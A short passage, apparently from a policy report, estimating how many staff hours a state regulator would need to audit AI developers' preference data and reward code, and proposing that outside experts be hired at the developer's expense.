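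Some checks on preference data still take little staff time. Re-judging 400 comparisons at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. Doing this twice a year for all 15 companies would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job, plus the cost of hiring people with the right expertise. Reading a developer's training code to find out what each reward measures is much slower, and a housing lawyer can't do it. A state attorney general's office, which may have no machine-learning specialists, would need the power to choose an outside expert and make the developer pay.
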